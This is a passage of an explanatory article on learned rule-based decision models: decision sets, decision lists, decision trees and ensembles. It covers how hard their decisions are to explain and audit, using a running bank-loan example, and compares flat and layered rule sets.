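# Layered learned decision rules and how far they can be explained and audited

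## Learned rules, the ways they are layered, and what an audit asks of them

A decision rule is a statement that if certain conditions hold for a case, a certain conclusion follows. Banks, hospitals and benefit offices wrote such rules by hand long before they had computers. A learned rule has the same form, but an algorithm derives it from records of past cases by looking for combinations of conditions that went together with one outcome. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) traces this line of work back at least to the 1970s. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) describes rules learned for diagnosing patients, spotting pupils likely to drop out of high school and predicting which defendants would commit a crime if released on bail. Rules are appealing in such settings because a doctor, a teacher or a judge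 can read them without knowing any statistics.

One rule covers only some cases, so a working system needs many rules and a procedure for cases where several apply or none does. This procedure is usually missing from the text of the rules, which causes much of the difficulty in explaining rule-based decisions.

### One loan application in several forms

Take a bank that records four yes-or-no features of each applicant: *job* (three or more years with the current employer), *mortgage* (has one), *missed payment* (at least one in the past year) and *guarantor* (someone else will pay if the applicant does not). From old files an algorithm has learned three rules, each with a weight that reflects how reliable the rule was on those files:

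1. If job and mortgage, then approve (weight 0.8).
2. If mortgage and missed payment, then refuse (weight 0.9).
3. If missed payment and guarantor, then approve (weight 0.7).

If none of the three rules applies to an applicant, the default rule refers them to a loan officer. Nora, a loan applicant, has all four features, so the conditions of all three rules hold. All three rules therefore fire, and their decisions conflict.

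The rules in a *decision set* have no order, and a person can read each one by itself. Lakkaraju and colleagues add a default label for cases that no rule covers and a tie-breaking function for cases that more than one rule covers. Their tie-breaker picks the rule with the highest F1 score, which combines how often a rule is right when it applies with the share of the relevant cases it catches. If the bank breaks ties by weight instead, rule 2 wins and Nora gets a refusal. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe cases that need the default or the tie-breaker as infrequent, but they made up 14% to 22% of cases across their data sets.

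A *flat rule set* goes straight from the features to a single conclusion. If the bank keeps only its approval rules, an applicant gets the loan by meeting every condition of at least one rule. Under these rules, Nora gets her loan. Logicians call this structure, an "or" of "ands", disjunctive normal form (DNF). The rules cannot conflict because they all point to the same conclusion. However, Yang (2024) points out in *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* that the only explanation for a negative decision is that every positive rule failed, which is a lot to take in when there are many rules.

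A *decision list* is an ordered chain of if and else-if rules in which the first rule that applies determines the outcome. Rivest (1987) introduced it in *Learning Decision Lists*. Sorted by weight, the bank's list has rule 2 first, then rules 1 and 3, and the loan officer last. Rule 2 applies to Nora's case, so it ends there with a refusal.

A *decision tree* tests one feature at a time and branches on the answer. The bank's tree might first test whether an applicant has a mortgage and, if so, whether they have missed a payment, with a yes leading to refusal. Nora follows this path. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is equivalent to a rule, and these rules can't conflict because each applicant follows exactly one path. Lists are more expressive than trees in the sense that Rivest proved: any tree with at most *k* tests on a path has an equivalent list with at most *k* conditions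 per rule, but some of these lists have no equivalent tree within the same limit.

### Four kinds of layering

Layering means that a rule's effect depends on other learned parts of the system. This dependence can come from rule order, voting, intermediate concepts or routing.

Ordering is the most familiar way to layer rules. An else-if rule applies only where every earlier rule failed. Suppose Tomas has a steady job and a mortgage, no missed payment and no guarantor. The bank approves his loan under rule 1, the second line of the list, and the obvious explanation to send him would be that he got the loan because of his job and mortgage. Nora has both too, but the bank turned her down. The difference is that she missed a payment, which is a condition in an earlier rule that did not apply to Tomas. Lakkaraju and colleagues print a medical list with the same problem. Its third line seems to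 link diabetes simply to body-mass index and an age of 60 or more, but because of the lines before it, it also requires that the patient is not at risk of depression and is not a smoker of 50 or older with a respiratory illness.

The letter to Tomas should have given a *sufficient reason*, which is a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. For Tomas, it consists of job, mortgage and no missed payment. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) argues that people will often fail to find such reasons by looking at a list. In one of its examples, with six features and seven lines, the second rule fires because features 2, 4 and 6 are true. The shortest sufficient reason is that 4 and 6 are true and 3 is false. Feature 3 does not occur in the rule that fired. Feature 2 does, but it does not matter because a later rule catches the same cases.

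Rivest offered an easier way to read a list, treating the early lines as exceptions and the later ones as the general pattern. Many people would explain a lending policy this way, and it probably works for a list as short as the bank's. Longer lists are harder to follow this way, because line 30 has 29 exceptions.

Yang argues that a decision set is also implicitly ordered if its tie-breaker always picks the highest-ranked rule. In Yang's example, a model predicts flu for a patient with a fever. If a higher-ranked rule predicts dysentery from blood in the stool, the explanation for flu should include the absence of blood. Yang's remedy is to let rules overlap only where they predict similar probabilities. Siala and colleagues proved a related result, that a fired rule gives a sufficient reason if no rule with a different conclusion overlaps it. They found that about 50% of the pairs with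 different conclusions overlapped among rules from Orange, a data-mining toolkit. The figure was 99% among rules from Boomer, which uses boosting (each new rule corrects errors that the earlier ones left). Two rules count as overlapping if both fire on even one possible input, so some of these pairs may rarely conflict in practice. Boomer also relies on overlap by design for its accuracy. In the bank's set, both pairs of rules with different conclusions overlap.

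In a vote, every rule that fires counts. For Nora, approval gets 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 and refusal gets 0.9, so the vote results in approval, whereas the same three rules with the same weights result in refusal when applied as a list. Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen profiles, and the two procedures differ only on Nora's, so a tester who tried the other fifteen would have missed the difference.

The list and the vote differ even more in their reasons than in their outcomes. Under the list, Nora's mortgage and missed payment are a sufficient reason for refusal, as in rule 2. Under the vote, a sufficient reason for approval takes three features: her job, her guarantor, and either the mortgage or the missed payment. No rule in the set has that condition. The *contrastive explanation*, a set of inputs whose change could alter the decision, also differs. Under the list, a clean payment record would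 have got Nora the loan, and her guarantor made no difference. Under the vote, losing the guarantor alone would turn approval into refusal. An *ensemble*, which combines the outputs of several models in one vote or weighted sum, works like the rule vote on a larger scale. In a random forest, which consists of many decision trees, one path fires in every tree, so there are always votes to count.

Voting and ordering look like procedures that stand outside the rules. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Structured Declarative Rule Sets*, showed how to write both of them as explicit layered rules. (The loan example has the skeleton of theirs, with features in place of letters.) Each rule gets a hidden feature that records whether the rule takes effect, and further rules over these hidden features then do the work of the outside procedure. With A, B and C as the hidden features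 of rules 1, 2 and 3, the bank's two systems look like this:

| | Weighted vote | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | A: job and mortgage | B: mortgage and missed payment |
| | B: mortgage and missed payment | A: job and mortgage, not B |
| | C: missed payment and guarantor | C: missed payment and guarantor, neither A nor B |
| Approve if | A and C; or A, not B; or C, not B | A; or C |
| Refuse if | B, not A; or B, not C | B |
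| Refer if | none of A, B, C | none of A, B, C |

The three rules and the default become nine rules for the vote and seven for the list, which can be applied without counting or ranking. For Nora, A, B and C all hold in the middle column, and the rule "A and C" gives approval. In the right-hand column, B holds and blocks A and C.

The weights no longer appear because the decisions depend only on which combinations of rules outvote which others. Rule 2 could have any weight between 0.8 and 1.5 without changing a decision. Above 1.5, it outvotes the other two together, and the vote becomes identical to the list. An auditor who receives the three rules without the weights cannot tell which policy the bank follows. With three rules, the rewriting fits in a small table, but *n* rules can fire in up to 2ⁿ combinations, which suggests why explanations of ensembles are hard to compute.

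An *intermediate concept* is a condition that some rules define and others use. Ideally, it has a meaning of its own, unlike the hidden features A, B and C, which are only bookkeeping. The bank could define *stable income* once, as three years in the job or a permanent contract, and use it in place of job in rule 1 and in a dozen other rules. This adds nothing to what the rules can express, as *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* (2021) notes; anyone can substitute the definition wherever the concept occurs. But if the definition is unfair to seasonal workers, an auditor can find the fault in one place and the bank can fix it there.

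The drawback is that a change to the definition affects every rule that uses it. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe how this can happen during learning. If the algorithm adds a new rule that concludes a concept an earlier rule already relies on, the earlier rule's meaning changes even though its wording does not. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) also says that intermediate concepts make rules easier to understand only if they mean something to the user. Bank staff know what a stable income is, for example, but would have little use for a concept that an algorithm had built from postcode, phone model and time of day.

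In 2020, Fürnkranz and colleagues wrote that no state-of-the-art rule learner could produce layered sets of this explicit kind. That has begun to change. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) presents a neural method that learns rules defining concepts in terms of one another. The method also learns a ranking of the concepts to prevent circular definitions. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) applies a standard mathematical optimization technique to networks of yes-or-no rules.

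Routing sends a case to another model. The bank's default already routes eight of the sixteen profiles to a person, the loan officer. If a neural network replaced the officer, the result would be a *hybrid model*, in which readable rules decide some cases and a black box decides the rest. The *transparency* of a hybrid model is the share of cases that the readable rules decide. Here the rules decide half of the profiles, but transparency could be far from one half because some profiles are much more common among real applicants than others.

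Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, build such models from trees whose end points may be labeled "defer" instead of giving an answer. Because the choice to defer is part of the tree, a person can always read why a case went to the black box, but not how the black box reached its answer. One of their experiments adds this routing on top of intermediate concepts. A first model turns photographs of birds into human-readable concepts, and a tree then uses the concepts to name the species or defers. The system matched the accuracy of one that used a network with 60,000 parameters in place of the tree, and it gave sufficient reasons for 57% of the data. Those reasons are stated in terms of the concepts, and the tree can't be used to check whether the first model recognized the concepts correctly.

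### What a builder can constrain

To keep the result readable, a builder can limit the rule language, the size of the model, or the search effort.

The language determines which features may appear, how many conditions a rule may combine, and whether rules may build on one another. The bank might ban postcodes and limit each rule to two conditions. A more restrictive language does not always make learning easier. Rivest showed that an algorithm can learn decision lists with at most *k* conditions per rule in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features and examples. Flat sets of at most *k* rules form a smaller class, but for *k* of two or more, no algorithm can learn them in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

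Size means the number of rules and their length. Lakkaraju and colleagues penalize both during learning, along with overlap, and trade them off against accuracy. However, a small set may leave many people to the default rule, and its brevity is then of little use. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with algorithms that guarantee a level of coverage, and reports an average coverage rate more than 2.5 times that of the next best method.

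Search effort is the work an algorithm does to compare candidate models. A greedy algorithm takes the best-looking next step and never goes back, while an exact one continues until it has ruled out any better model of the permitted kind. For trees that may defer, Schwartz and colleagues found that the extra effort made little difference. Over 15 real data sets, one exact and two greedy methods differed in error by at most 0.60 percentage points on average. On several small data sets the gap was much larger, up to 10.9 points, but no method was consistently better.

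### Explaining a decision and auditing a system

Explaining a decision means giving someone the reason for it. An *audit* is a check, by someone other than the builder, of whether the system decides as it should. The auditor may read the system, query it or examine its outcomes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) counts data, code, logs, fairness and organizational procedures among the things that auditors review. A bank can explain every refusal truthfully and still fail an audit if the policy behind the refusals is bad.

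People want different things from such a system. Nora will want to know why she got this decision and what would change it. Her loan officer may want to work out the result by hand, and a regulator may ask whether the bank treats groups of applicants alike.

Somebody who has the complete rules, with their order, weights and definitions, can in principle answer Nora's questions by reading them. A sufficient reason explains why the decision was made, and a contrastive explanation identifies what would change it, although finding either may take a computer for long lists and ensembles. The logic doesn't show which changes Nora can make. She might find a guarantor, for example, but she cannot undo a missed payment. The loan officer's question is about *simulatability*, how quickly and correctly a person can work out the output by hand. Reading the rules shows whether that is possible at all,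 but how well it goes also depends on the person, and only tests with people can measure that.

An outside auditor often cannot read the rules. Querying every combination of features would reveal the bank's entire policy, but this takes sixteen queries with four yes-or-no features and about 1.1 trillion with forty. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who can query decisions together with their explanations and look for inconsistencies, as when two applicants receive the same stated reason and opposite outcomes. These auditors can need a very large number of queries, particularly when there are many features. The number depends heavily on how local the explanations are, because if each one applies to only a handful of possible applicants, the auditor will rarely find two applicants whose decisions could contradict each other. Access to the rules avoids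 this difficulty, provided the bank actually uses those rules.

Reading the rules also cannot settle whether they treat groups equally. An auditor can see whether sex or nationality occurs as a condition, and can flag features that might stand in for something else, as a mortgage might for age. But how many people in each group the bank refuses depends on how the features are distributed among its applicants. Suppose that 30 of every 100 older applicants have both a mortgage and a missed payment, compared with 10 of every 100 younger ones. The list then refuses older applicants at three times the rate of younger ones, under a rule that never mentions age. This difference alone does not prove the rule unfair, because the people it refuses may default more often. To find out, the auditor needs repayment records, but the bank has these only for people it lent to, so they cannot show whether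 an applicant it refused, such as Nora, would have repaid.

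## How hard it is to compute an explanation when models are combined

The time needed to work out the reason for a decision from a system's complete rules depends on the kind of model, and for some kinds it can grow beyond any practical limit. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, based a definition of interpretability on this difference. For a given question about a single decision, such as what smallest change would reverse a refusal, one kind of model is more interpretable than another if the question falls into a lower complexity class for the first kind. This is usually called *computational interpretability*.

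Complexity classes sort problems by how the effort of solving them grows with the size of the input:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, for example in time proportional to the square of the input's length.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "no" has such a proof.
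- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer got the answers to NP problems for free.
- #P contains counting problems, which ask how many solutions exist and not just whether there is one.

A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that problems hard for any of the last four classes have no polynomial-time algorithm.

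### Five questions about one decision

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with ensembles on five such questions. Nora's approval by the bank's weighted vote can illustrate all five.

*Checking a sufficient reason* means testing whether a given set of Nora's values guarantees the decision. Her job and guarantor are not enough, because an applicant with both but neither a mortgage nor a missed payment goes to the loan officer. A *minimum sufficient reason* is the smallest set of values that guarantees the decision. For Nora, that set has three values. The *minimum change* is the smallest number of features that must change to alter the decision. For Nora it is one, since losing the guarantor is enough. *Counting completions* means fixing some values and counting how many of the matching profiles get a given decision. If the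 job and the guarantor are fixed, the vote approves three of the four matching profiles.

*Shapley values* divide the output among the features. If an observer knows nothing about Nora and considers all sixteen profiles equally likely, the probability of approval is 5/16 (about 0.31). As the observer learns her values one by one, the probability changes until it reaches 1. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in probability when the observer learns it, taken over all orders in which the observer could learn the four features. Nora's job and guarantor get about 0.32 each, and her mortgage and missed payment about 0.03 each. Unless the model's structure offers a shortcut, the calculation requires the probability of approval for every subset of features. Four features have sixteen subsets, and each additional feature doubles that number.

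Bassan and colleagues combined their own proofs with earlier ones to fill in the table below. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, like a credit scorecard. The models in each ensemble vote, with or without weights, so the ensembles include random forests and boosted trees.

| Question | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
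|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley value | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The first row matters to an auditor who wants to verify the reasons in a bank's letters. With a single tree, the auditor removes the branches that contradict the stated values and checks whether all the remaining end points give the same decision. With a scorecard, the auditor only needs to set every other feature to its least favorable value and check whether the decision stays the same. With either kind of ensemble, one counterexample shows that a reason is false, but a true reason may have no short proof, so the auditor may be unable to certify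 a correct letter.

A refused applicant most wants to know the smallest change that would have led to approval. A program can find this change in a tree by working upward from the end points, and in a scorecard by changing the most heavily weighted features first. For an ensemble, anybody can test a proposed change by running the model again, but it is much harder to show that no smaller change would have worked, and therefore that the bank did not ask too much of the applicant.

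Finding a change to the features that would reverse a decision is often feasible in practice, because useful changes are small. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) observe in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that, for any model that runs quickly, you can try changing every set of up to *k* features. With forty yes-or-no features and at most three changes, that takes 10,700 trials. An outside auditor who can only query the system could do this too. This shortcut doesn't work for a sufficient reason, which must hold for every profile that shares the stated values.

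Finding the minimum sufficient reason is the problem that is hard even for one tree. A set of values guarantees Nora's decision only if it blocks every path that leads to a different decision, so the task is to find the fewest values that together block all those paths. Problems of this form, called hitting-set problems, are NP-complete in general, and Barceló and colleagues proved that this one is NP-complete for trees. For a scorecard, by contrast, picking the values that count most in favor of the decision always works. For an ensemble, there are many candidate sets, and even checking one is hard.

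The last two rows concern a model's general tendencies, such as the share of profiles with a guarantor that it approves, or how much the guarantor contributed to one approval. For a tree, a program can add up the answer one end point at a time. It cannot do this for a scorecard, because many different combinations of features can reach the threshold. Small whole-number weights remove the difficulty for a single scorecard, but Bassan and colleagues proved that it remains for ensembles of such scorecards. Even when the answers are easy to compute, an auditor should read them with care, because the count treats all profiles as equally common and the Shapley analysis assumes that features are independent, and neither assumption holds for a bank's real applicants.

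### Why voting makes the questions hard

An ensemble can be hard to explain even when every model in it is very small. For example, any flat set of *n* rules with three conditions each can be reproduced by small trees that vote. Each rule becomes a tree with four end points, which votes yes if all three conditions hold and no otherwise. Adding *n* − 1 dummy trees that always vote yes brings the total to 2*n* − 1 votes. A majority is then *n*, so the ensemble answers yes exactly when at least one of the original rules fires. Checking what the ensemble guarantees is therefore as hard as checking what the rules jointly guarantee. Bassan and colleagues proved that all five questions stay hard for ensembles of constant-size models, whether these are trees, linear models or neural networks.

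Reducing the number of linear models does not help much either. Suppose each feature that an applicant has adds a fixed number of points. One model votes yes if the total is above 1,000, the other votes yes if it is below 1,000, and a tie between the two votes counts as a yes. Only an applicant with exactly 1,000 points then gets a no. To certify that everyone gets a yes, an auditor would have to show that no selection of the point values adds up to exactly 1,000. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the *subset-sum problem*, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues used it to prove that checking a reason and finding a minimum change are already hard with two linear models. Their proof that finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard uses five.

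This result is less alarming for a real pair of scorecards, because subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. With small whole-number points, a computer can list every pair of totals an applicant can reach on the two scorecards, and the list stays short.

With decision trees, each applicant ends up at one end point, or leaf, in each tree, and the combination of leaves determines all the votes. Three trees with 8 leaves each have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. To check a stated reason, a program can go through all 512 and discard those that conflict with the stated values or are impossible, such as when one leaf requires a mortgage and another requires no mortgage. If any remaining combination leads to a different decision, the reason is false. The program can also count the completions, or ways to fill in the unstated values, by adding up the profiles that the remaining combinations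 cover.

With 100 such trees there are 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10⁹⁰. Most are contradictory, since forty yes-or-no features allow only 1.1 trillion profiles, but even 1.1 trillion is far too many to check for each letter. In general, *k* trees with *m* leaves each have *m*ᵏ combinations. For a small fixed *k*, this number is polynomial in *m*, and Bassan and colleagues showed that four of the five questions are then tractable. The exception is again the minimum sufficient reason. Finding a *subset-minimal* reason, a somewhat weaker requirement, is also tractable. No feature can be dropped from such a reason, although a different reason might be shorter.

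Bassan and colleagues conclude from this that a few deep trees are easier to compute with than many shallow ones. The 100 small trees have 800 leaves in total. Three trees with 267 leaves each have about as many leaves but only 19 million combinations of them, which a computer can go through quickly.

All the hardness results also apply to *stacking*, in which a further model takes the outputs of the base models as its inputs and makes the final decision, provided that this model is of a type that can act as a majority vote. Trees, linear models and neural networks all meet this condition. Neural networks are the one case in which combining models does not raise the complexity class of computing an explanation, because an ensemble of networks can be rewritten as a single network that is not much larger. The complexity class is already high for a single network.

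### Lists, flat rule sets and depth

Explanations can be hard to compute even for a decision list, which looks easier to explain than an ensemble. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a subset-minimal reason for every list, unless P = NP. Such an algorithm does exist for decision trees.

They also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input can receive a given answer from a decision list. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a lending policy. Each constraint becomes a rule that refuses everyone who violates it, and the last rule approves whoever is left. Some applicant can get a loan if and only if the puzzle has a solution. An auditor who finds an approval rule at the bottom of a long list may therefore be unable to tell whether it could apply to anyone.

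Explanations are also hard to compute for flat rule sets. When a flat set gives a positive decision, finding a subset-minimal reason for it is at least as hard as any problem in NP or coNP. Ordyniak and colleagues showed that the problem stays hard for a single list or set even if the number of conditions per rule has a fixed upper bound. It becomes tractable if the number of rules is small or, for an ensemble of lists or sets, if both the number of models and the number of rules in each are small. A builder who caps the conditions per rule, which Rivest showed makes decision lists easy to learn, therefore still has a hard explanation problem.

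All these results concern *short* reasons, however. A true reason is always available, since the applicant's complete record is one. Usually the rules themselves offer something better:

- In a flat set, the conditions of the rule that fired guarantee a positive decision.
- In a decision list, it is enough to take the rule that fired and add one failed condition from every earlier line with a different conclusion. This gives the reason for Tomas's loan: his job, his mortgage and the absence of a missed payment.
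- In a forest, one can collect the conditions along the paths of the trees that voted with the majority.

The hard part of computing an explanation is finding which conditions can be left out. If a flat set contains the rules "job and mortgage" and "mortgage but no job", then a mortgage alone guarantees approval, but you have to combine the two rules to see this. How many conditions are unnecessary depends on the layering. In a list, the number can grow with every earlier line. In a forest of 100 trees with three tests per path, the 51 votes of a bare majority can involve up to 153 conditions, which may well cover every feature in the data. The hardness results show how much computation it can take to reduce these conditions to an explanation that fits in a letter.

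There are fewer theoretical results for layers stacked on top of each other. Barceló and colleagues compared neural networks of different depths. The questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers, so the usual complexity classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. They therefore used a finer scale, whose levels correspond to the depth of circuits made of majority votes. They proved that for networks with 3*t* + 3 layers, the minimum-change problem is hard for level *t* of this scale and lies within level 3*t* + 7. The problem therefore lies within level 10 for networks with 6 layers (*t* = 1) and is hard for level 11 for networks with 36 layers (*t* = 11). If the levels are distinct, as theorists assume, then networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36. The proof covers only this one question and only networks whose weights have few digits,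 and it does not establish a difference between 6 layers and 7.

Rules with intermediate concepts are closer to the logical circuits that Ordyniak and colleagues studied. They proved that explanation problems are tractable for circuits with a limited number of majority votes and a small *rankwidth*, a measure of how tangled the connections are. The condition does not limit depth, so by this measure a deep stack of definitions in which each concept feeds into one or two others could be easier to explain than a shallow one in which everything depends on everything else.

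### What logic solvers manage in practice

"Hard" here means that no fast algorithm works on every input, so the models people actually train may not be hard cases. SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to satisfy a large set of logical constraints, routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used them and related tools to compute formal explanations.

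In a survey of the field, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general method, which is to translate the model into constraints, fix the applicant's feature values, and then release them one at a time. After each release, the solver looks for a profile that would get a different decision. If none exists, the feature was unnecessary and stays free; otherwise, it goes back to its fixed value. One pass through the features yields a subset-minimal reason.

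For Nora's approval by vote, the solver might begin by releasing her job. Without it, refusal wins the vote by 0.9 to 0.7, so the job stays in the reason. The solver can drop her mortgage, because the other three values guarantee approval whether or not she has one. The missed payment then has to stay, since an applicant with neither a mortgage nor a missed payment goes to the loan officer, and the guarantor has to stay too. The resulting explanation is that Nora got the loan because of her job, her missed payment and her guarantor. If the solver had released the missed payment before the mortgage, the explanation would have included the mortgage instead of the missed payment.

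A pass of this kind takes only one solver call per feature, but it can miss the shortest reason. In a small example from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, the first rule in a list gives a negative answer if features 1 and 2 both hold, the second gives a positive answer if feature 3 does not hold, and the last gives a negative answer in all other cases. For a case with all three features, features 1 and 2 together guarantee the negative answer and neither can be dropped, yet feature 3 alone also guarantees it. Finding the shortest reason requires a separate optimization in addition to the solver calls.

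The experiments on decision lists went well even though the problem has no fast algorithm. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used a standard rule learner to train 360 lists on 72 data sets, and the lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules. On a laptop, the solver found every subset-minimal reason for every case in the data within the limit of 30 minutes per list. They left out newer algorithms that aim for very short lists, because these produced lists with only a couple of rules, which would not have tested the solver.

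Tree ensembles are a harder test. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) explained 3,755 predictions of boosted trees trained on 21 data sets. The models had 50 trees per class, each with a depth of at most three or four, so the number of possible leaf combinations was enormous. Finding one subset-minimal sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average, with a median of 0.27 seconds. Finding one contrastive explanation took about half as long on average. No run reached the five-minute limit.

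They also computed a stronger kind of contrastive explanation, which specifies both what to change and what to keep. Nora, whom the bank's decision list refused, would learn from it that a clean payment record gets her the loan as long as she keeps her job and mortgage, whatever happens to her guarantor. Computing each explanation took 2.1 seconds on average. The median explanation involved changing one feature and keeping seven others fixed.

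The solver had more trouble listing *all* the closest profiles with a different decision. It ran out of time in 428 cases (11%), and one of the cases it finished had 17,697 such profiles. An auditor can therefore quickly find out whether a small change would reverse a decision, but may not get a complete list of such changes as quickly.

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, get complete answers another way. They translate a whole random forest once into a logical circuit of a special form. A program can then use the circuit to find all the sufficient reasons and all the shortest changes for any decision. They tested this on forests of 15 to 100 trees with a depth of 4. The translation takes more computation than a single solver query, and they have no useful bound on how long it takes in the worst case. They say solvers can still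 handle larger forests but normally return one explanation at a time. For an auditor examining thousands of decisions by the same model, translating the forest once may still take less computation overall.

These results remove much of the worry about worst cases, at least for models of this size. The data sets of Ignatiev and colleagues had 27 features on average and at most 60, and the neural networks they explained had at most 1,121 parameters. The same methods may not scale to thousands of features or much larger ensembles. They also require the complete model, so an outsider who can only submit queries cannot use them.

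### What computing time leaves out

Complexity classes describe how the effort of computing an explanation grows as models get larger, so they are a poor guide to any particular model. The bank's staff can explain its list of three rules over the phone, even though the list belongs to a class for which explanation is hard. A tree with ten thousand leaves belongs to an easy class, but nobody could take it in as a whole. The advice to prefer a few deep trees also considers only computing effort. Explanations are easier to compute for three trees with 267 leaves than for a hundred small ones, but the three trees may be no easier for a person to read.

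The ranking also depends on the question. In the table, the smallest sufficient reason is easier to compute for a linear model than for a tree, but a count is easier to compute for a tree. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present their definition as the right account of interpretability, since most other definitions refer to what people understand.

An explanation that is quick to compute can still be too long to use. In experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, a sufficient reason had nine features on average for the boosted trees and almost twenty for the neural networks. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls size one of the most visible limitations of the formal approach and proposes accepting reasons that hold with high probability instead of always. Reasons are long partly because they must hold for every conceivable profile, including impossible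 ones such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Solvers can exclude such profiles if someone specifies them.

A case may also have many possible reasons. In the experiments with decision lists, the average number of subset-minimal reasons per case was as high as 22.7 on some data sets. If a solver returns only one, the result depends on the order in which it happens to release the features. Nora could receive a letter that lists a missed payment among the reasons for her approval. This would be correct, because the bank has a rule that approves applicants with a missed payment and a guarantor, but she would probably think it was a mistake.

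*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) uses a form of logic programming that makes it easier to build in preferences between explanations, such as avoiding certain features. However, the method did not scale well to large forests in tests on 20 data sets. Somebody at the bank would also still have to decide which reasons an applicant is likely to find sensible.

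## Flat and layered rule sets compared for length and learning

Intermediate concepts can make a rule set much shorter without changing any of its decisions. The standard example is *parity*, which is whether an even number of features hold. In *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, Florian Beck and Johannes Fürnkranz express parity for five features as a flat set of 16 rules and as a layered set of 8.

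A flat rule set for this task needs at least 16 rules, each mentioning all five features. A rule that left out a feature would cover two profiles that differ only in that feature, and one of them would have an odd number of features present. Each rule can therefore cover only one profile, and 16 profiles have an even number of features present.

The layered set builds up the answer in four steps:

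1. *Even-45* holds if features 4 and 5 both hold or both fail.
2. *Even-345* holds if feature 3 holds and even-45 fails, or the reverse.
3. *Even-2345* combines feature 2 with even-345 in the same way.
4. The final answer combines feature 1 with even-2345 in the same way.

Each step uses two rules with two conditions each, so the layered set has 8 rules and 16 conditions, while the flat set has 80 conditions. In general, *n* features need 2ⁿ⁻¹ flat rules but only 2(*n* − 1) layered ones. Twenty features therefore need 524,288 flat rules or 38 layered ones.

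Few practical decisions depend on whether a count is even. *On the Incremental Construction of Deep Rule Theories* (Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh, 2022) gives the less extreme example of recognizing a pair in a hand of cards. To detect a pair of a single rank, such as sixes, in a hand of *c* cards, a flat set needs one rule for each pair of positions, for example "card 1 is a six and card 2 is a six". There are *c*(*c* − 1)/2 such rules with two conditions each, so the set has *c*(*c* − 1) conditions.

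A nested description divides the hand into halves. A hand with a pair of sixes has either a six in each half or two in one half. Checking for a six in each half takes *c* conditions, one for each of the *c* cards. Checking for two sixes within a half is the original problem with half as many cards. If N(*c*) is the number of conditions for *c* cards, then N(*c*) = *c* + 2N(*c*/2), which equals *c* log₂ *c* when *c* is a power of two.

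To detect at least two sixes among four cards, the flat rule set uses 4 × 3 = 12 conditions and the nested one uses 4 × 2 = 8. The nested rule holds if card 1 or card 2 is a six and card 3 or card 4 is a six, if cards 1 and 2 are both sixes, or if cards 3 and 4 are both sixes. With six ranks, the flat set has 72 conditions and the nested one has 48. The saving is a third for four cards and grows with the size of the hand. For sixteen cards and one rank, the totals are 240 and 64.

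Layering adds no expressive power, but a flat set that makes the same decisions can be exponentially longer. Seidl gives an example in *Reason with SAT for Rule Learning* with three requirements: *a* or *b*; *c* or *d*; and either *e* or both *f* and *g*. In layered form, this takes seven conditions. A flat set must list every way of meeting all three requirements, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules and 28 conditions. Application forms often have this structure. If a bank asks for ten things and accepts either of two documents for each, the flat version of its policy has 1,024 rules.

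How much layering shortens a rule set also depends on what a single rule may express. Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh consider rules that require at least *m* of *n* conditions in *Generalizing conjunctive and disjunctive rule learning to learning m-of-n concepts*. "At least two of these four cards are sixes" has four conditions, so covering six ranks takes 24 conditions, half as many as the nested description. Ghosh, Malioutov and Meel propose a similar rule language, modeled on medical checklists, in *Classification Rules in Relaxed Logical Form*. Allowing counting rules may therefore make layers unnecessary for this kind of task. However, a short counting rule can conceal many cases, since "at least five of these ten symptoms" stands for 252 flat rules.

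### How algorithms invent intermediate concepts

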